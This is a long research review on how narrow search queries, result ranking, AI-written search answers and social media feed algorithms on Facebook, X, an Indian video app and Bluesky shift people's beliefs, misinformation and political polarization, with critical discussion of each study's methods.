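Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how people's beliefs change when a search engine closely follows the wording of their queries. They ran 21 studies using Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing, and a search engine and chatbot of their own. They recruited 9,906 people and analysed the answers of 8,877. They argue that people's beliefs shape their queries, the engine returns results that match those queries, and people then change their beliefs less than they would have after seeing broader results.

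The researchers asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated which way each query leaned. Most queries were neutral, and the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. Queries tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of these people said they had worded the query to confirm their belief.

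The researchers then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 (crime rates) to 1.39 (nuclear energy) standard deviations. The wording alone did not seem to cause this, because the beliefs of 251 other people did not differ when they saw identical results under different queries about caffeine.

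A search could also affect what people did next. Dutch students who searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home 52% of the time, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

Leung and Urminsky found that people's initial beliefs predicted their later beliefs more strongly when they searched with their own queries than with a balanced one. They asked 751 people to rate the health effects of caffeine and write a search query. Half then searched Google with their own query and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks", before everyone rated caffeine again. A one-point difference in initial ratings predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards among people who used their own query, and a 0.55-point difference among those who used the balanced one.

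The balanced query reduced the disagreement by a statistically significant amount, but most of it remained. The researchers estimated that the direction of the query accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Effects were much larger in the earlier studies because they gave everyone a one-sided query, which most people don't write for themselves. Among 73 common Google searches about caffeine, 26% were one-sided.

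These results seem to conflict with Trielli and Diakopoulos's study of American election searches. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) recounts that partisans in that study used different queries but got very similar results, which the researchers called a "mainstreaming effect". The difference in topic may explain the conflict. Leung and Urminsky concentrated on caffeine partly because they thought search engines were unlikely to adjust their results for it, as they might for a political controversy. If they were right, the narrow search effect may be stronger for everyday questions about health or money than for elections.

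### Warning people or broadening the results

Asking people to think about the opposite query can reduce the effect of a one-sided search. Leung and Urminsky asked some participants, before they searched, to consider how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs. Without this prompt, people who searched for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.67 points more positive about it than people who searched for its risks. With the prompt, the gap was 0.87 points. The researchers call the prompt's effect limited, although it cut the gap by about half. Asking people to search a second time did not help, but only 130 people took part in that test.

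Changing the results shifted people's views without any effort on their part. In one study, 770 people used the researchers' search engine to find out how age affects thinking. Some got Google's results for their own query, and others got a mixture of positive and negative results whatever they had typed. The second group ended up more positive about ageing, scoring 3.88 points to the first group's 3.28. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot a question on the same subject. The researchers had instructed it to give either the most relevant answer or a balanced one of the same maximum length. People who got the balanced answer again ended up more positive, scoring 3.98 points to the other group's 3.40.

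In both studies, people rated the broader answers about as useful and relevant as the narrower ones. This matters because a company would hesitate to broaden results if users disliked them. However, the age studies show only that broader results moved the average opinion. Only the study of the whole chain tested whether people who began with opposite beliefs came closer together.

Broader results can also do harm when one side of a question is false. For example, balanced results on where Barack Obama was born will show the false claim that he was born outside the United States to people who would otherwise have missed it. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge this and expect broader results to help less on topics where people strongly resist changing their minds.

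### What the order of results can do

Even when two people get the same pages, the order of those pages may influence them. The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who later led the browsing study, tested this in a 2015 paper and called it the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate. He is not the Epstein who led the study of values on X.

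Participants read short descriptions of the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine with 30 real web pages. Some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw those favouring the opponent first. Everyone then chose again, and the researchers measured the percentage increase in the number of people supporting the candidate their ranking favoured.

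In three small experiments that asked Americans about an Australian election, the increase ranged from 36.7% to 63.3%. It was 37.1% in a larger version with 2,100 Americans. The most realistic experiment recruited 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. Most of them knew the candidates well, and the increase was 10.6%.

These percentages measure the increase in a candidate's supporters, but are easy to misread as the share of people who changed their minds. In the larger American experiment, support for the favoured candidates rose from 701 to 961 of the 1,400 people who saw biased rankings. That is 37.1% more supporters, but a net gain of only 18.6% of those people. In India, support rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150, a net gain of 3.6% of participants. Zweig makes this objection in *Watching the watchers* and puts the Indian effect at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.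 She also criticises the widely quoted figure of 80%, which comes from searching many small subgroups for the largest effect.

A small shift could still decide a close election. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race as:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters who are online, u is the share of online voters who are undecided, and VMP is the percentage increase in supporters. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, a VMP of 25% gives a margin of 2 percentage points. With the Indian figure of 10.6%, the margin is about 0.8 points.

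Later experiments have also found the effect, although those described here come from Epstein's own institute. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) used a British election and found an increase of 39.0%. A warning that the ranking was biased cut this to 22.1%, and a more detailed one cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found increases of 17.8% to 30.9% on three subjects, including fracking and artificial intelligence, among people without strong views on them.

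The rankings in these experiments were far more lopsided than those Robertson and colleagues later recorded on Google. In the 2017 experiments, participants couldn't change the query, so they couldn't search for the other candidate by name. They also voted immediately after reading, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might fade within hours. They expect repeated exposure to strengthen it, and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, reports larger shifts after several exposures. The experiments show that a biased order can sway undecided people, but not that any real search engine has such a bias.

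### When people search to check false news

A common piece of advice for spotting misinformation is to look the story up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They took popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, and professional fact-checkers judged whether each was true. Participants rated the articles with or without encouragement to search online first. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

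| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. The same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Google search required, separate groups | +10.7 | +15 |

In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to false.

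Aslett and colleagues think the cause is often a data void, a topic on which a search engine can find little reliable material. Serious newspapers may not have covered a false story's claim, and fact-checks take days or weeks to appear, if they appear at all. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy the story from each other. A search then returns several pages that agree, and a careful reader may take them for independent confirmation.

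The wording of a query can lead people into a data void. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches about it that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches with "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use that phrase, so the search engine matched it to the sites that used it.

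In the fifth experiment, about 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article reduced these figures to 57% and 18%. Searching this way resembles the narrow search effect, except that the slanted words come from the article rather than from the reader's belief.

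Belief in false articles rose only among people whose results included unreliable sites. This fits the data-void explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the results. People who paste a headline into Google may also be more trusting in other ways. The fact-checkers also often disagreed, and when the researchers kept only the articles with a clearer verdict, the effect was in the same direction but no longer significant in two of the first four experiments.

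The table also shows that, in the experiments with separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles at least as much as in false ones, and the increase was largest for true articles from low-quality sites. Searching therefore seems to make people more likely to believe articles in general, which is useful if most of what they check is true.

Searching can also correct false beliefs. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, down from 2.2 to 1.9 on the study's scale. The abundance of reliable material about the pandemic by then can't fully explain this result, because Aslett and colleagues found that searching had the opposite effect with new articles about COVID-19. Even on a well-covered subject, there may be a data void, with little reliable material to find, around a very recent or oddly worded claim.

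### Answers written by AI

In most of these experiments, people saw a list of links. Google now often puts an AI Overview, an answer its AI writes from web pages, above the list. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes these answers as the first result Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see. According to *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), they appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions in early 2026.

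The rate varies greatly by subject. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports an Overview for 93.8% of queries asking what a particular American politician was known for, but for only 4.8% of queries on topics that had started trending within the past five days. If the low rate also holds for new false stories, people who check them will still mostly see links, and the data voids that Aslett and colleagues describe will remain.

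A written answer can change opinions by itself. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four disputed health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations in the direction of their emphasis. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Attitudes changed slightly more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle.

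Xu and colleagues chose which side each summary took, so their experiment measures the effect of a one-sided answer, not how often Google gives one. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined questions about pregnancy and baby care and found no evidence that answers matched the positive or negative tone of the query. That is encouraging, though most sources may agree on these subjects. ChatGPT did less well in Leung and Urminsky's studies. People who saw GPT-3.5's answers to opposite queries ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. Newer models may respond differently.

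AI answers may also leave people with fewer chances to notice disagreement, because a reader who stops at the answer sees only the views it includes. In an earlier paper, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein's group found that a box giving the answer directly can reduce the time people spend searching and the number of results they click on.

### Relevance without an aim to confirm

Search engineers aim for relevance, which is usually what users want. Someone who asks for the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need to know its height, and an engine that answers "caffeine health risks" with pages about risks is doing what the user asked. Few users are looking for agreement. In the three search-engine and chatbot studies where Leung and Urminsky report people's motives, 5% to 11% of participants said they had worded their query to confirm what they believed. The results can still confirm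 people's beliefs, because those beliefs influenced how they worded the query.

Search rankings can favour a candidate without anyone intending it. Epstein and Robertson point out that rankings depend partly on a site's popularity. A popular candidate could therefore rise in the results, gain supporters and rise further, in a feedback loop like those in social feeds. They call their model of this process highly conjectural.

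Search companies sometimes show something other than the closest match to a query. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that AI answers appear much less often in some cases and suggests that Google is using editorial discretion it hasn't disclosed. Leung and Urminsky found that Bing's AI changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. It did this inconsistently, and when they tested it on caffeine, people's beliefs again followed the direction of the query.

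## What happens to opinions when a feed algorithm is switched on or off

Most of the search experiments lasted a single sitting, but people open their feeds every day, often for years. To measure how a feed affects opinions, researchers have to change it for weeks on a platform people already use. The simplest change is to replace the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. When researchers did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, political attitudes did not measurably change. In 2023, another team switched off the algorithm on X and also found no measurable change. But they also switched it on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and those people's opinions moved to the right.

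### Three experiments during the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had consented. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject an experiment only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the results. Meta's researchers also worked on the studies, but the lead academics had the final say over the writing. The experiments lasted three months and covered the vote on 3 November and the dispute over its result.

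Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. The researchers expected this to reduce polarization on political issues, among other effects, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, they did not differ significantly from users with the algorithmic feed in issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

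Some of the changes in content were large only in relative terms. Andy Guess of Princeton University told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that the share of the feed from untrustworthy sources nearly doubled, but from below 3%.

A second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. These people saw much less political news and clicked on less partisan news. Their opinions did not detectably change, but they became worse at recognising recent news events. Guess explained that most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares therefore took away more good information than bad. The decline in news knowledge suggests that the surveys could detect at least some effects of a changed feed.

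Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers affect opinions. They used Facebook's estimates of the politics of users, groups and Pages (public profiles for organisations and public figures). The median American user got 50.4% of their feed from sources on their own side and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than 75% from their own side. Posts counted as "like-minded" because of their source, so a recipe from a friend with the same politics would qualify. Only 6.9% of the median user's feed was about politics.

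The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 people. For a random half, they moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed. On a typical day, people with an unchanged feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People with the altered feed saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning than to sources on the other side. The people with the altered feed also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

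Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.) of zero, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of them. None of their 272 estimates for particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, was statistically significant.

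### What the null results leave open

The results show that three months of a different Facebook feed would not noticeably calm American politics. Guess suggests the effects might be so small because politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook, and because Facebook is only one of the places where they get information. Nyhan and colleagues add that people may be especially hard to persuade during a bitter presidential campaign.

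Three months is short compared with the years many participants had already spent on Facebook. If the platform had shaped their opinions in 2012, changing their feed in 2020 might not reverse that. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and older members, but they say experiments with people who have just joined are still needed. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content. Increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it does not make them less polarized.

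Several of Nyhan and colleagues' scales measure how closely people's views match those of their own political side. This suits a study of polarization, but it could miss a general shift in one direction. If a feed moved everybody slightly to the right, conservatives would score higher and liberals lower, so much of the change would cancel out in the average.

### Meta's emergency changes to the feed

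After the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these 63 "break-glass" changes overlapped with the experiments and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. For more than half of the three months, the experiments therefore compared the chronological feed with this temporary algorithm rather than Facebook's usual one.

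Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes don't explain all of the difference between the feeds. Suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts for every 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, which is still fewer than 100. Meta made the changes almost six weeks into the experiment, so their average effect was probably smaller. However, the two teams defined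 untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also compared Facebook before and after the election without a control group, so a surge in false stories could have hidden part of the drop.

The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions stand, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had warned in the paper that another ranking might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them.

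The authors' reply is fair, but it narrows the finding. The experiment shows that a chronological feed did not change attitudes compared with Facebook's ranking in late 2020. It is weaker evidence about the ranking Facebook used in ordinary months, which Meta restored in March 2021. The problem is less serious for Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups had algorithmic feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

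Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a company could temporarily improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are watching. They offer no evidence that Meta did this. But platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms the way researchers have to register their plans in advance.

### An experiment X did not run

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. In July 2023, the polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% on the chronological one.

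The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of those recruited, 4,965 completed the final survey. About half of them had to change feeds, so the study contained two experiments. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on and 626 kept it off. Among those who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched the algorithm off and 1,918 kept it on.

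The table shows effects in standard deviations, relative to people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. For political attitudes, a positive number means a shift towards conservative positions.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
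| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization, but switching it off had no significant effect. The group that switched off was three times as large as the group that switched on, so a lack of participants does not explain the null result. If switching off had moved the combined attitudes back by 0.12 standard deviations, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

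The combined shift of 0.12 standard deviations is about as large as the leftward shift that Chmel and colleagues produced with progressive creators. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly double it. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the shift, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample is too small to be sure.

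The results for partisanship and affective polarization agree with those from Meta's platforms. People did not change party or come to dislike the other side more, even though they changed their views on immigration, crime or Ukraine. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to move in a few weeks. Affective polarization can change, though, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) changed it with rankings designed for that purpose.

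### What the algorithm added and removed

To see how the feeds differed, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The extension had 784 users at the start and 599 at the end. A language model then classified the posts by their politics and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---:|---:|
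| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

After allowing for differences between users, the researchers estimate that posts from news outlets appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Roland Hodler, one of the researchers, said in the University of St. Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), that it was shocking to see activists' simplistic statements promoted over good journalism. The chronological feed is a convenient baseline but has biases of its own. It gives more space to accounts that post more often, and many news outlets post all day, which probably explains part of the difference.

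The algorithm amplified conservative posts by about 20% and liberal ones by about 3%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, partly because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. On average, people who switched the algorithm on got a feed that still leaned liberal, though somewhat less than before, and contained much less news.

The slant of the posts doesn't fully explain who changed their minds. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. Yet Republicans and Independents were the ones whose opinions seemed to move. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that they may have been readier to accept conservative arguments. Getting those arguments from activists instead of news outlets may also have mattered, but the experiment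 can't separate the effect of the source from that of the slant because the algorithm changed both at once.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The algorithm shows a user posts from activists they don't follow. The user likes some of these posts and follows the activists who wrote them. Those activists' later posts also appear in the chronological feed, so the user keeps seeing them after switching the algorithm off.

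To test this, the researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 s.d., than people who had stayed on the chronological feed, but no more news outlets or liberal accounts. People who had switched the algorithm off followed similar kinds of accounts to those who had kept it on. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in a chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on.

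The evidence for each step is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. For example, 11.7% of the people who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Only 270 people in the first group shared the lists of accounts they followed, so the difference comes to about ten people. The estimate of 9 percentage points is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers infer that its effects last by comparing new users of the algorithmic feed with people who had used it before the study.

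That comparison does fit the explanation well. The table shows the average answers of all four groups at the end.

| Attitude | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Switched off | Stayed algorithmic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |

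The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. If the algorithm caused this pattern, it took effect within seven weeks and had little further effect after that, since people who had used it for longer were no more conservative than people who had just started. In the small opinion model described earlier, something like an anchor would be holding their opinions in place. But people were randomly assigned only within each starting feed, so the similarity between the three groups could be a coincidence.

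Followed accounts may not be needed to explain the asymmetry, because people can keep an opinion once they have formed it. If a post persuades someone that the Trump investigations are unfair, they have no particular reason to change their mind when the posts stop. However, Chmel and colleagues found smaller effects after the election, which hints that some changes fade.

### People who had chosen the chronological feed

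The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured only in people who had chosen not to use X's default feed. They were slightly older than people who used the default feed, more of them had a college education (63% compared with 56%), and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry between switching on and switching off. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both which feed people chose and how they reacted to losing it.

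The idea that first exposure has lasting effects also has a problem. Because the algorithmic feed is the default, most people on the chronological feed had probably seen it before. If it had changed their opinions then, seeing it again should have had less effect. Perhaps they had switched away from it quickly, or the algorithm had changed since then; Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment. A clearer test would start with people who had never used X.

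The researchers could check which feed people were using only for participants who ran the browser extension, and 89% of that group were using the one they had been assigned. In the whole sample, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some people ignored their assignment, but this is a fairly minor problem because it would normally make the effect look smaller than it was.

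The experiment tested X's feed as it was in the summer of 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump and three years before the company cut the weight of replies. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued in comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that a feed that amplifies whatever gets attention could push opinions in a different direction in another country. The experiment doesn't explain why X's feed favoured conservative posts.

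Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment yet. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) discusses it and models how engagement changes when a platform switches to a chronological feed. In the model, users engage less overall and spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. That fits the idea that a chronological feed still depends on earlier choices, but the model does not test whether opinions change.

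### How far this explains the results from Facebook

Nearly everyone in the Facebook and Instagram experiments was used to an algorithmic feed, so the experiments resemble the half of Gauthier and colleagues' study in which people switched the algorithm off. On that reading, both studies found the same thing. Meta's algorithms may have influenced people years earlier by suggesting friends, groups and Pages, whose posts would still have appeared in a chronological feed.

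This explanation fits the chronological feed but fits Nyhan and colleagues' experiment less well. That experiment reduced content from like-minded friends, groups and Pages, even if the user had chosen to follow them. If followed accounts kept opinions in place, cutting their posts by about a third for three months should have had some effect. Either opinions no longer depended on those accounts, or Facebook had not had much influence in the first place.

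A simpler explanation is that X is much more political. Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts on X as political, while Facebook's own software classified about 7% as political for its median user. The methods differ, but not enough to explain a gap that large. The two projects also concentrated on different attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views about policy and current events, and would have reported no effect if they had measured only partisanship and affective polarization.

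### Random posts in India

On an app where people hardly follow anyone, old follows can't prolong an algorithm's influence after it is switched off. The economist Aarushi Kalra studied such an app in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025). The app, which she calls "TipTop" to protect its identity, is an Indian platform similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the company replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for 2 million users and kept the normal algorithm for another 6 million for comparison. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one.

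Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi. She focused mainly on "toxic" posts, those that Google's Perspective software scored as abusive, and especially on those attacking India's Muslim minority. In the first month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the comparison group. They also spent 35% less time on the app, which would be a large loss for the company if it made the change permanent.

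The averages combine opposite changes, because random posts made everyone's feed more like the average feed. The fifth of users with the most toxic feeds before the experiment saw about half as many toxic posts as similar people in the comparison group, who saw 38 a month. The fifth with the least toxic feeds saw 13 instead of 10, but did not share more toxic posts.

People with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than the one in what they saw. When they did come across a toxic post, they were more likely to share it. Kalra describes this with a formula:

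s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

Here s is the toxic share of what a user passes on, q is the toxic share of their feed, and p is their own taste for such posts. The number θ measures the feed's influence. If θ were 0, people would share according to taste alone, and if it were 1, they would share the same mix they saw. Kalra estimates θ at 0.16. If a user's feed and taste are both 10% toxic, halving the toxic share of the feed to 5% lowers the toxic share of what they pass on to only about 9%.

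The formula treats taste as fixed, so it can't show whether years of personalised recommendations created that taste. To estimate θ, Kalra also assumes that the algorithm had matched each user's taste exactly before the experiment. Her survey of more than 8,000 people is more direct evidence about opinions. Those with random feeds had the same political attitudes as the others, and she could rule out differences of 5 percentage points. However, even the telephone surveys with better response rates reached only about 40% of the people they tried. A difference of 5 points would also be about as large as some of the effects on X.

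The experiment also differs from its registered plan. Kalra planned to assign whole neighbourhoods and villages, with 4 million users in all, and to finish by April (*Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, 2023). Her paper instead describes assigning individuals and continuing until the end of the year. Assigning individuals is sound, but the change means readers can be less sure that she chose every analysis in advance.

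Evidence from TipTop supports the finding that switching an algorithm off leaves political attitudes much as they were, and on TipTop the accounts people follow can't be the reason. It doesn't show whether the algorithm had changed those attitudes earlier. In a newer summary, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributes the drop in views of toxic posts mainly to lower app use among people with a strong interest in such posts. In the survey, these people reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar posts.

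## What happens when the ranking is redesigned

Switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. On Facebook in 2020, it gave people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts. If the first two changes made people more hostile to the other party and the third made them less so, the effects could have cancelled out. Researchers have therefore started to write their own rankings, so that they can test whether a particular change matters.

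### Changing a feed without the company's help

One method uses a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their web browser. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server. Software there scores each post, for example for hostility, and sends the posts back in a new order. This adds a delay of one to three seconds, and the comparison group waits just as long, so a slower page can't explain any difference between the groups. Volunteers keep their own accounts and still follow the same people. However, the extension works only on a computer, and it mostly has to use posts that X has already selected.

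The other method uses Bluesky, a social network similar to X where anyone can publish a ranking for users to choose as their feed. Researchers can collect every public post, decide which ones to consider and order them by their own rules. This gives them much more control, but only on a fairly small network whose users lean left.

### Hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and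 they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and ran two experiments side by side. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a comparison group with an unchanged feed. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days, and then the new rankings ran for a week. 1,256 people finished the study.

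The table shows the effects on scales from 0 to 100, relative to the comparison groups. All of them are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

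The researchers compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a two-point change sound dramatic, but the true effect of moving hostile posts down could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 points. The emotional effects seem to have been brief, because they no longer appeared in surveys after the experiment.

The two effects were also nearly equal in size, which is puzzling. Moving hostile posts down cut the number people saw by 91%, while the other experiment raised it by 23%. If each hostile post had the same influence, the first effect should have been about four times as large as the second. The estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain the similarity. The added posts may also have been more provocative than the ones people were used to, since they came from strangers' feeds.

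Still, a week of this change had an effect that three months of fewer like-minded posts on Facebook did not. Nyhan and colleagues moved down all posts from like-minded sources, political or not, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of causing the harm. This narrower targeting is a good reason to expect a larger effect. But X is also far more political than Facebook, which might explain some of the difference, and nobody has run both experiments on the same platform.

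Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group, and liked 4.15% compared with 4.96%. A company would care about losing more than a third of its reposts, so the experiment was too small to show that the change wouldn't reduce engagement on X. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

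### Three feeds on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) wrote the whole ranking themselves. They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first was chronological. The second ranked posts by predicted engagement, based on what the user had engaged with before and what was popular across Bluesky.

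The third feed, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", took the engagement ranking and reordered the political posts. It moved down posts likely to be toxic and posts by people who had posted more than five times that day. It moved up posts likely to be constructive, meaning they made a reasoned point without disrespect.

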